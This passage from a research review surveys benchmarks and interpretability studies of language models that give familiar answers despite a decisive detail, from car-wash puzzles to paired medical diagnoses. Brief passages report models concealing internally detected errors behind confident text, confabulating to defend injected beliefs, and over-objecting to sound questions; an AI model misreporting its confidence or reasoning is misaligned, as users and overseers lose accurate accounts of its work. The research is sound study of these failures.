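Here pA is the rate of choosing the exceptional action (driving) when the requirement is present, and pR is the rate when it is absent. A model that always says "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its selectivity is 0, even though it scores 100% on the car wash question. A model that always says "walk" also has a selectivity of 0. Only a model that always says "drive" for washing the car and "walk" for buying the gift card has a selectivity of 1.

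Many tests address only the first question. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 brainteasers, including one about whether to walk or drive to the return lot when returning a rental car. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning scored highest, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored lowest, at 39.7%. The benchmark has no version of the rental question in which walking is right, so a model that habitually recommends driving would be credited with common sense. The same limitation applies to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) and *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), which tested their prompts only on the original question.

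### How distance competes with the errand

Li and colleagues first examined seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers can read the probability of each possible next word directly from these models instead of collecting sample answers. The team placed the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" at each one. They then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is close.

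Their score is the log probability of "walk" minus the log probability of "drive". A score of zero means the two words are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "walk" over "drive" by about 2.7.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a score of 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. Needing the car reduced the model's preference for walking, but "walk" was still about 130 times as likely as "drive" for the car wash 10 metres away. Both scores fell as the distance grew. Among the distances tested, "drive" first became more likely than "walk" at 5 km for the coffee shop and 2 km for the car wash.

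A model that treated the car as indispensable would prefer driving at every distance. But six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres in all six wordings of the question, and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 km. In every model, the curve for the car wash had roughly the same shape as the curve for coffee, but was lower. Li and colleagues conclude that needing the car influences the decision but does not determine it. They found the same pattern for filling up at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre.

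The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six wordings. But its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, "walk" was only about two and a half times as likely as "drive", so a small shift was enough to change the answer. The success did not carry over to Wunderlich's test, where the same model chose driving in only one of ten runs.

The similar shapes are weaker evidence than they sound. The correlations between the curves were at least 0.80, but any two curves that fall fairly steadily with distance will correlate strongly. A model that fully understood the errand might also become more confident about driving as the distance grew, because it would have two reasons to drive. In another of these sweeps, where a cheaper shop didn't offer the service the customer needed, the paired curves were again similar even though five of six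 models chose correctly at every price. The evidence of failure at the car wash is that six models preferred the wrong action at short distances.

The size of the shift also varies with distance. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.8 points at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so these results don't show how they would answer if they could reason first.

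### Which requirements the models miss

To see how common the error is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which includes 142 everyday questions with an unstated requirement. In some, as in the car wash question, an object must be at the destination. In others, a sofa is too heavy to carry, a shop doesn't offer the service, a flat tyre makes the car unsafe to drive, or a store is closed.

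Fourteen models answered each question ten times, and their average accuracy was 84.2%. On questions where an object must be present, it was only 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds. The models also differed widely on these questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, Claude Opus 4.6 81%, GPT-5.4 61% and Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, 29%. GPT-OSS-120B, which had given driving the higher probability in the earlier test, scored 32%.

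Accuracy was also higher when the misleading cue was weaker. Nineteen scenarios had three versions with cues of different strengths, such as a car wash 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or two miles away. Accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 76% with the middle one and 84% with the weakest. This agrees with the distance experiment and shows that an accuracy figure depends heavily on how tempting the test writers made the wrong answer.

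HOB also has 141 questions with the requirement removed, and the models averaged 73.9% on them. That suggests over-correction, but the evidence is weak because the rewritten questions differ from the originals in much more than the requirement. When the researchers later audited 100 pairs, only four met their standard for a minimal pair.

The grading was unreliable as well. A language model graded the answers to HOB's questions after seeing what each question was meant to test. To test this method, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. On questions where the original requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 right answers wrong when its instructions described that requirement. It graded all 480 answers correctly when its instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the response. So a grader can over-correct too, and its mistakes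 can make the models it grades appear to over-correct.

### CORE-100

The second benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ as little as possible. In one scenario, the only change is that a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. The two versions differ in length by at most two words.

Five people rated each version, and at least four of them had to prefer the same action. Two other people compared the versions to check that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers finalized the scenarios before testing any model. In July 2026, ten models with default reasoning settings answered each version seven times, choosing between two options.

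| Model | Requirement present (pA) | Requirement absent (pR) | Selectivity (S) | pA where an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
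| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the exceptional action when the requirement was present, so it would have a perfect score on an ordinary test. But it also chose that action 18% of the time when the requirement was absent, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, which puts it fourth.

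You can work out how much the ordinary test flatters a model by comparing pA with the model's average accuracy on the two versions, which is (pA + 1 − pR) / 2. For Claude Opus 4.6 the average is about 0.91, so the ordinary test overstates its performance by about 0.09. In general, the difference is

½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

which is half of the over-correction rate minus the rate at which the model misses the requirement. An ordinary test therefore flatters any model that over-corrects more often than it misses things, and all ten models did.

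The raters' selectivity was 0.867, which only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded. But this figure is optimistic, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios, dropping any where people disagreed about what to do. New raters would probably do somewhat worse on the same questions, and the models ahead of or just behind the raters might then compare more favourably.

Selectivity also weights both errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to a car wash leaves the car unwashed. Some of the over-correction may therefore be reasonable caution, especially when the model has to choose between two options and can't explain that either would work.

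No researcher had tried to fix these models for the experiment, though their developers may well have trained them on the car wash question or something like it. The models over-corrected at roughly the same rate for every kind of requirement, between 19% and 28%, whereas a simple reflex learned from such training would probably have caused the most over-correction on similar questions. When a task required an object to be present, the models' main error was still missing that requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

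Li and colleagues also tested versions that stated the requirement, such as by adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B from 87% to 98%, while an irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference. So these models usually act on the requirement when it is stated, and most of their misses come from failing to infer it when it isn't. General prompts to think about requirements rarely improved selectivity.

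### Noticing an obstacle and carrying on

In the CORE-100 scenarios, one of the two options always works. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when the request itself is impossible. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests with an impossible step hidden among prices, times and other numbers. For example, someone might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, fill a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. The right response is to point out the problem instead of providing the plan.

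Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, and eight of the twelve models in less than 30%. These figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers tried the requests on strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, kept those that at least one model got wrong, and rewrote the rest. Every SaliTrap request also contains something impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score, as it would on the car wash question alone.

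In both studies, models made more errors when the cues were more tempting. On SaliTrap, models avoided the trap less often when a request contained more numbers. Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they varied the strength of the cue within the same scenario, while the SaliTrap result only compares different requests.

The two rankings, however, are quite different. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4% of the traps on SaliTrap, which put it tenth out of twelve. GPT-5.4 was ninth out of ten on CORE-100 and fourth on SaliTrap. If both results came from a single ability to notice decisive details, the rankings should agree more. But picking the better of two workable options is also a different task from refusing a request, and some models may be more willing to refuse.

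Wu and colleagues also checked whether models noticed the obstacle and still did as asked. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this in 44% of its answers. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86% of the time after recognising the obstacle, but this excludes the cases in which it recognised the obstacle and refused. Including those cases lowers the figure to about 60%. The same calculation gives less than 20% for Claude Opus 4.7.

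Wu and colleagues then went back to the cases where four models had noticed the obstacle but still complied, and asked those models about the obstacle alone, without the surrounding task. The models identified it more than 90% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that they have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. That's convincing for these cases, though not very surprising, because the models had already mentioned the obstacle in their first answers. The result doesn't show what the models knew in the cases where they never mentioned it.

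### Paired diagnoses

The problem is more serious in medicine. Many diseases share symptoms, so a single fact in a patient's history can make an otherwise obvious diagnosis wrong. Jonathan Kim and colleagues reported in 2025, using a test called mARC-QA, that inflexible reasoning limits language models on clinical problems.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of written cases to measure this. The name comes from the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar approach when the problem calls for a different one.

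They started from DDXPlus, a dataset of simulated patients that gives probabilities for the possible diagnoses. They selected patients whose correct diagnosis and its closest rival differed in probability by less than 0.5%. A language model turned each patient's data into a first-person description. They also identified the detail that favoured the correct diagnosis, and a language model replaced it with one typical of the rival, leaving the rest of the case unchanged.

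In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. Someone in his family has had a collapsed lung. In the first version, the patient has had one too, and the official diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the edited version, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and the official diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lungs. Chen and colleagues' baseline model diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

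Their main measure, the bias trap rate, looks only at pairs where the model diagnosed the unedited case correctly. It is the share of those pairs in which the model gave the same diagnosis again for the edited case. These are percentages for some of the 17 systems they tested:

| Model | Unedited case right | Both cases right | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 |
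| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 | 11.3 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1 | 11.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5 | 11.4 | 43.3 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0 | 7.2 | 66.1 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9 | 3.2 | 36.7 |

Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 diagnosed the unedited case correctly in about 54. For the edited cases in those pairs, it repeated the original diagnosis 28 times, switched to the correct one 16 times, and gave another wrong answer 10 times. Repeating the original diagnosis was its most common response, so it wasn't just answering at random after the edit.

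The trap rate alone isn't a good way to rank models. Lingshu-7B has the lowest rate in the table, but it got 85% of the unedited cases wrong, and the rate excludes those cases. GPT-5 has a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it got both the unedited and edited versions of a case right more often than any other model tested without a special system around it.

The low scores on the unedited cases are also a reason for caution. The researchers deliberately chose patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally likely, so the official answer may not be the only sensible one. Four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%, which is reassuring about the edits. But they did not diagnose the cases blind, so their ratings don't show how often doctors would make the same mistakes.

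In the automatic check, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each edited case pointed to the rival diagnosis, and a pair stayed in the test only if at least two of them agreed that it did. When the same three models took the test, they often gave the original diagnosis instead. They may be much better at recognising a suggested diagnosis than at producing it themselves, although the suggestion may also make them more likely to agree.

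### Does a larger model do better?

Chen and colleagues argue that scale doesn't help, and that larger models may be more vulnerable because they learn the usual patterns so well. Their results don't really establish this. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have high trap rates, but OpenAI and Google don't publish the models' sizes, so we can't tell from these results how size affects the trap rate.

The Qwen3 models make a better comparison because they belong to one family. The trap rate was 54.2% for the model with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), 43.5% for the one with 32 billion, and 43.3% for the largest, which has 235 billion. The largest uses only about 22 billion of its parameters at a time, so it isn't just a bigger version of the others. Three models are too few to settle the question, but within this family there is no sign that size makes the problem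 worse.

The share of pairs with both diagnoses right stayed between 11.3% and 11.9%, which supports the weaker claim that these larger models were no better at the whole task. All the models date from 2025, so the results don't show how newer ones would do.

In about 35% of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the decisive detail. In about 43% it mentioned the detail but didn't analyse it enough, and in 22% it explained the detail in a way that fit the wrong diagnosis. So in roughly two thirds of its errors, GPT-5 mentioned the detail and still gave the familiar diagnosis. GPT-5 itself sorted these errors, and people checked only a sample, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, they fit with the river-crossing answer in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated the new weight limit but kept the old plan.

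Chen and colleagues also built a system around Qwen3-32B that looks up medical literature and compares the evidence for each possible diagnosis. It lowered the trap rate from 43.5% to 33.8% and raised the share of pairs with both diagnoses right from 11.9% to 24.2%. Part of the gain came from practice on 853 cases from the same benchmark's training set, during which another model flagged its errors. The test cases were new but of the same kind, so the results don't show whether the system would improve on other kinds of problem.

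### From written cases to patients

Gemini 2.5 Pro's trap rate of 60.9% doesn't mean that it would misdiagnose that share of patients, or even of unusual patients. Half of the test's cases are edited, while the misleading combinations may be rare in a clinic. The test also covers only 49 diseases, a small part of medicine.

The models' task also differs from a doctor's, because they have to name a diagnosis from a finished description. A doctor can ask another question, examine the patient or order a test, so they don't have to decide between a collapsed lung and a pulmonary embolism from the history alone. A model that listed both and recommended a scan would be more useful than one that guessed right, but it would get no credit for this when only a single diagnosis is marked. The written cases are easier than practice in one way, because they always include the decisive detail, which a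 real patient may leave out.

The trap rate also doesn't show how often a model suspects an exception when the usual diagnosis is right. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the typical signs of a common illness, but in 10 of them a decisive detail points to something else. A model that misses half of the exceptions gets 5 of these patients wrong. If it also suspects an exception in 10% of the other 990, it raises 99 false alarms. Whether that's acceptable depends on the illness, since missing a pulmonary embolism can be fatal, while an unnecessary scan usually isn't. To measure a particular model's effect, researchers would have to test it on real patients, with exceptions as common as they are in practice, and compare the results with those of doctors working without it.

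## Why models fall back on the familiar answer

GPT-5 often mentioned the decisive detail in a patient's history but still gave the familiar diagnosis, so overlooking that detail can't explain all of its errors.

One explanation is that training a model to predict text makes it favour whatever usually comes next, and a famous puzzle is usually followed by its famous solution. Inside the model, a remembered answer may also compete with the facts in the prompt and override them. Or the model may produce an answer early and then keep to it, because the rest of the text has to fit the beginning.

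These explanations could all be true, but they predict different things. If training statistics cause the errors, errors should be more frequent when the original problem is more common in the training data. If the model has the right information but the familiar answer outweighs it, strengthening that information should change the answer. If the model commits to an answer too early, a mistake near the start should be hard to correct later.

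### The pull of common text

Song and colleagues trace models' weak inhibitory control partly to next-word training, which rewards completing a pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, had already tested this idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (Autoregression here means predicting each piece of text from the text before it.)

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with a single right answer, where a system that has learned the procedure should do equally well on common and rare cases. In one task, the model decodes a message by moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Moving 13 places is no more complicated than moving two, but it is about 60 times as common in internet text, because people use it to hide things like puzzle hints. Both models did much better with 13. GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages when the answer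 was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

Some of the mistakes look like a pull towards common text. Given 29 letters to count, GPT-4 answered 30, a much more common number. Other mistakes show only that rare tasks are harder. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, to get 622.4. When the task was to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It had not fallen back on the familiar formula, which would have given 622.4 again.

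McCoy and colleagues explain the pull using Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well the prompt fits the answer, and the second is how common the answer is to begin with. A model's estimate of fit is never perfect, so several answers remain possible and the common ones have an advantage. If the model could identify exactly which answer fits, the second factor would make no difference. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it calculated these two factors, not that it actually does so.

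Training a model to reason weakens the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words about as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% and 100%), though it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. The difference in accuracy reappeared when the tasks were harder. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order much better than into reverse order. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

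o1-preview dates from 2024, but the disguised paradoxes that Avena and colleagues gave to models from 2026 suggest that familiarity still helps.

### When the familiar reading is the better bet

Bayes' rule also shows why noticing a changed word may not be enough. In this invented example, text of a certain shape is the standard puzzle 1,000 times for every time that it is a deliberately altered version. One word doesn't fit the standard puzzle, and that word is 50 times likelier if the writer meant the change than if it was a slip. The odds in favour of the standard puzzle are then

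1,000/1 × 1/50 = 20/1

which is a probability of about 95%. A reader who reasons this way has noticed the word and given it the right weight, and still answers the standard puzzle. The word would have to be 1,000 times likelier under the altered reading just to make the two readings equally probable. A second clue, independent of the first and just as strong, would be enough to reverse the verdict. Together they count for 50 × 50 = 2,500, which makes the odds 2.5 to 1 in favour of the altered version.

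Assuming the familiar meaning is often sensible, because people mistype and misremember. If somebody asks you to convert kilometres to "mils", they almost certainly mean miles, although a mil is a real unit (a thousandth of an inch). You might guess differently in a machine shop, because the odds depend on who is asking. Similarly, if a model uses odds that suit the average user, they will be wrong for someone who has carefully written an unusual specification, or for a researcher who has altered a puzzle on purpose. When both readings are plausible, a good answer makes the chosen reading explicit, because otherwise the user has no way to notice that the model answered the more common question instead.

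This defence covers some of the altered puzzles, such as the ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction", but not the car wash question, because a stated wish to wash the car is not a plausible typing error. It also doesn't explain most of the errors on RoR-Bench, since telling models to take the wording literally recovered little of the lost accuracy. The statistical account applies even when nothing in the question looks like a mistake. A model may have learned to associate short distances with walking, and this association can outweigh the stated purpose of washing the car.

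### Common facts crowding out rare ones

If frequency causes familiar-answer errors, models' wrong answers should tend to name more common things than the correct answers do. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that, in about 40 to 70% of wrong answers to factual questions, the person or thing the model named was more popular than the correct one. This is weak evidence, because you would expect about half even if popularity had no influence, and probably more when the correct answer is obscure. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) sorted 200 errors into three types and found no significant link between the type of error and the subject's popularity, although less popular facts did go wrong slightly more often.

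These are correlations, and rare facts may differ from common ones in other ways. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on artificial data. The data contained pairs of statements that shared most of their tokens but differed in one part and had different endings. The researchers made one kind of statement 2 to 100 times as frequent as the other and kept everything else the same.

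They then measured how often the rare statement's opening led to the common statement's ending:

R = HR / RR

HR is the rate at which the model wrongly gives the common ending to the rare opening, and RR is the rate at which it correctly gives that ending to the common opening. Dividing HR by RR accounts for models that haven't learned the common statement well.

R rose linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 adds as many errors as going from 50:1 to 100:1. This trend can't continue forever, because R can hardly go above 1. Since the researchers set the ratio themselves, the result is causal evidence that imbalance alone can produce the error, even when the training data contains nothing false. The statements were meaningless random tokens, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error on real problems comes from imbalance.

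The errors also increased with the amount of shared text, which Zhang and colleagues measure by dividing the length of the whole statement by the length of the part that makes it different. One model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un. The researchers count one of the prompt's seven tokens, "singer", as distinguishing, so the ratio is 7. An altered puzzle that differs from the original by one word in a hundred has a ratio of about 100, so on this account, smaller edits are easier to miss.

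In one reported example, GPT-4o was asked about a dead cat put into Schrödinger's box. When the prompt described this briefly, the model gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive. When the prompt listed the rest of the box's contents at more length, the model answered 50%, as in the famous thought experiment with a living cat. The example illustrates the problem well, but it consists of only one pair of answers.

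More surprisingly, larger models made more of these errors. Chen and colleagues suspected the same in medical diagnosis, but in their own results for the Qwen3 family, the larger models were no easier to trap. A model trained only on artificial pairs may also behave quite differently from one trained on a large part of the internet.

Zhang and colleagues went on to change the models' output, which tests whether the detail still has any influence when the model gets the answer wrong. Their method compares two sets of probabilities for the next word, one from the full prompt X and one from a copy X′ with the distinguishing words hidden:

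score(word) = log P(word | X) − log P(word | X′)

A word scores zero if it is just as likely without the detail, and above zero if the detail makes it more likely. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen-Chat answered a question about a famous African researcher in machine learning with Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Bengio is still a likely answer when "African" is hidden, so the subtraction lowers his score.

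On proverbs that had to end in an unusual word, the method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9% and Mistral 7B's from 31.3% to 42.5%. So in at least some of the errors, the detail that made the problem different had affected the probabilities, but not enough to change the answer. Both models still got more than half of the proverbs wrong. In all three of the paper's test sets, the right answer conflicts with familiar knowledge, so the scores don't show how the method affects questions where the familiar answer is right.

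### Recall and reasoning inside a model

A few researchers have looked for this competition inside the model. An attention head is a small component that brings information from earlier words to the current one. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) examines the heads of GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, using prompts that contradict a known fact. For example, a prompt might be a statement that Google developed the iPhone, followed by a question about who developed it. Some heads favour copying "Google" from the prompt, while two others favour the stored answer, "Apple".

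When the researchers switched off those two heads, the share of stored answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. Because this was an intervention, it shows that the heads affect how often GPT-2 gives the stored answer. But even with the heads working, GPT-2 nearly always copied the prompt, which is the opposite of a familiar-answer error.

The two heads may suppress copying in general rather than look up facts, a possibility raised in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025). If so, they would also work against a true statement in the prompt. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings but found much less specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off a couple of heads probably wouldn't stop newer models from wrongly giving the familiar answer.

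Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for something more general. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each question, just before the answer. They averaged them over questions that need reasoning, such as arithmetic, and over questions that need recall, such as naming a capital city. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

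r = mean activation (reasoning) − mean activation (recall)

Questions that GPT-4o had rated as needing more reasoning lay further along this direction, with a correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. The correlation alone doesn't show that the direction has any effect on the answer. So Hong and colleagues also added a multiple of r to the activations while the model was answering:

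new activation = old activation + α × r

A positive α pushes the model towards the state typical of reasoning questions, and a negative α towards the state typical of recall. Pushing the model along this direction affects its answers, but by very different amounts in different models. On the reasoning questions of a broad academic test, a positive α raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 29.2% to 44.7% and Llama 3 8B's from 24.2% to 33.5%, but Mistral 7B's only from 20.8% to 21.7%.

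Another of their results is less relevant to familiar-answer errors than it sounds. They took 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and where its internal state didn't match the kind of question. Pushing the state the other way raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But accuracy could only go up from 0%, and this test doesn't show how many right answers the same push would make wrong.

One of these questions asks how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of another wave travelling at speed v. Llama reasoned its way to the wrong answer, v/4. After a push towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed is still v. More reasoning therefore doesn't always help, and to choose which way to push a model, you would need to know which kind of mistake it is about to make.

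Hong and colleagues also compared well-known school maths problems with versions that change the numbers. Pushing the models away from reasoning hurt performance more on the changed versions, which suggests that recall helps with the well-known ones. But the same method solves both versions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model gives up a familiar method when it no longer works. The four models were also small and answered without extended reasoning. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that a direction found in a model might change with further training, which would make it less reliable for checking whether fine-tuning fixed the problem.

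### Registering an error without acting on it

A model might also detect that something is wrong and still give the wrong answer. To look for this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts whether its answer is wrong. They usually report the probe's AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

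In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on competition maths problems. On new problems, the probes' AUROC was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B, but 0.74 for the 7B version and 0.85 for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models' stated confidence was almost as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). Yuan and colleagues conclude that models internally detect errors that they conceal in their text.

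That claim goes further than the evidence, because a probe can succeed by detecting how hard a problem is. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem tests for this. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was still higher for wrong attempts (0.48) than for right ones (0.28). The reasoning model showed no such difference, though only 14 problems were available for that comparison.

They then tried to use the signal to correct the errors, mostly without success. When Qwen2.5-3B made 12 attempts at each problem, picking the attempt with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, while taking the most common answer gave 75%. Blending in activations from a correct solution reduced accuracy on one set of problems from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects errors but doesn't cause them. But mixing in activations from a different text could disrupt almost any computation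 in the model, so its failure doesn't prove much about what causes the original mistake.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, linked such a signal to behaviour more successfully. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, then saw its own answers and judged whether they were right. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A probe of the model's activations at the line break just after an answer predicted which wrong answers the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the analysis. The best prediction from outward signs, such as stated confidence, reached about 0.72.

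When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at that line break helped the model flag errors again, so the signal affects checking. The signal was much worse at predicting which corrections would succeed (0.61). The experiment also begins after the model has answered, and it uses trivia, where the model may not know the answer.

Flawed questions are closer to problems where one detail changes the answer. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected flawed science questions. Qwen2.5-72B pointed out the flaw in 10.8% of cases when told only to answer, but in 95% when asked whether the question had an issue. For GPT-4, the figures were 34.9% and 88.1%.

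In one example, a test set is half positive and half negative, and a classifier has a reported accuracy of 95%, precision of 90% and recall of 85%. Recall is the share of real positives that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right. These figures are incompatible. In a test set of 200, the classifier finds 85 of the 100 positives and misses 15. If those 85 are 90% of its positive verdicts, it also raises about 9 false alarms. That makes about 24 errors, so the accuracy is about 88%. GPT-4 identified the contradiction when asked to look for one. When asked only for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, it calculated 0.874 and didn't mention the contradiction. That answer is defensible, because F1 doesn't depend on accuracy.

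As with SaliTrap, though, all of the test questions were flawed, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) also included sound questions. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly disputed a false premise. When told to point out false assumptions, it disputed 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, a difference of only 17 points. Most of the apparent improvement came from the model objecting more often, whether or not the question was sound. Still, a probe on the model's activations was somewhat better than the instruction alone at choosing which questions to challenge, so the activations contained some useful information that the model's answers did not reflect.

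Models may also be more likely to check a problem when it lacks the information they need to answer. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added unsupported statements to school maths problems. When asked "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the statement was instead "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, although the original problem gave no price. Four small models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to object when the added statement was usable than when it was useless.

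Madiraju points out that accepting the $3 is reasonable, because people normally accept what the person asking a question tells them. But the result suggests why models so easily give a familiar answer when it is wrong. A missing number stops the calculation, while a familiar method that no longer applies usually still produces an answer. Models can even write that a physics formula is invalid and then use it.

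### Carrying on once the answer has begun

Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap they found to the way models generate text. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and unless something makes it check first whether the question is sound, it starts answering as if it were. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two prompts doesn't test it, because the prompts differ in the task as well as in when the model has to assess the question.

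Madiraju has more direct evidence that early text constrains what follows. He took step-by-step solutions, deleted or falsified one intermediate number, and had a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, continue from there. When the change came early, the model reached the right answer in 42% of cases after a deletion and 19% after a falsification. When it came late, the figures were 98% and 35%. The model flagged the false number only about a third of the time, although it could have checked the number against the problem. So the model could usually fill a late gap, but it tended to build on a wrong number.

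A model may partly commit to an answer before it writes anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) identified a direction in the activations that predicted a model's final answer before its written reasoning began. Pushing the activations along that direction often flipped the answer, and was more effective than pushing them along an unrelated one. Sometimes the reasoning then introduced a false premise early on to support the new answer. In other cases the reasoning was largely correct, but the conclusion didn't follow from it. The paper doesn't establish whether the push changes an answer the model has already chosen or something else that affects the answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports a similar early signal for a model's decisions about whether to use a tool.

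A model can misreport the question to fit a mistaken belief about it. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a model a false belief about what the user wanted by altering its activations, not its prompt. In its reasoning, the model then confidently misdescribed the request and defended the false version when contradicted. This resembles o1's claim that the chicken was one of the ducks, but nobody had altered o1's activations, so the cause may be different.

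Early commitment would also help explain why a model can get the same problem right on one attempt and wrong on another, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the round-table problem. If the first few words determine which solution the model pursues, small random differences in them could change the answer. To test this, you could cut off wrong solutions at different points, have the model continue each one many times, and see where the chance of a right answer drops sharply.

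### The same mistakes in people

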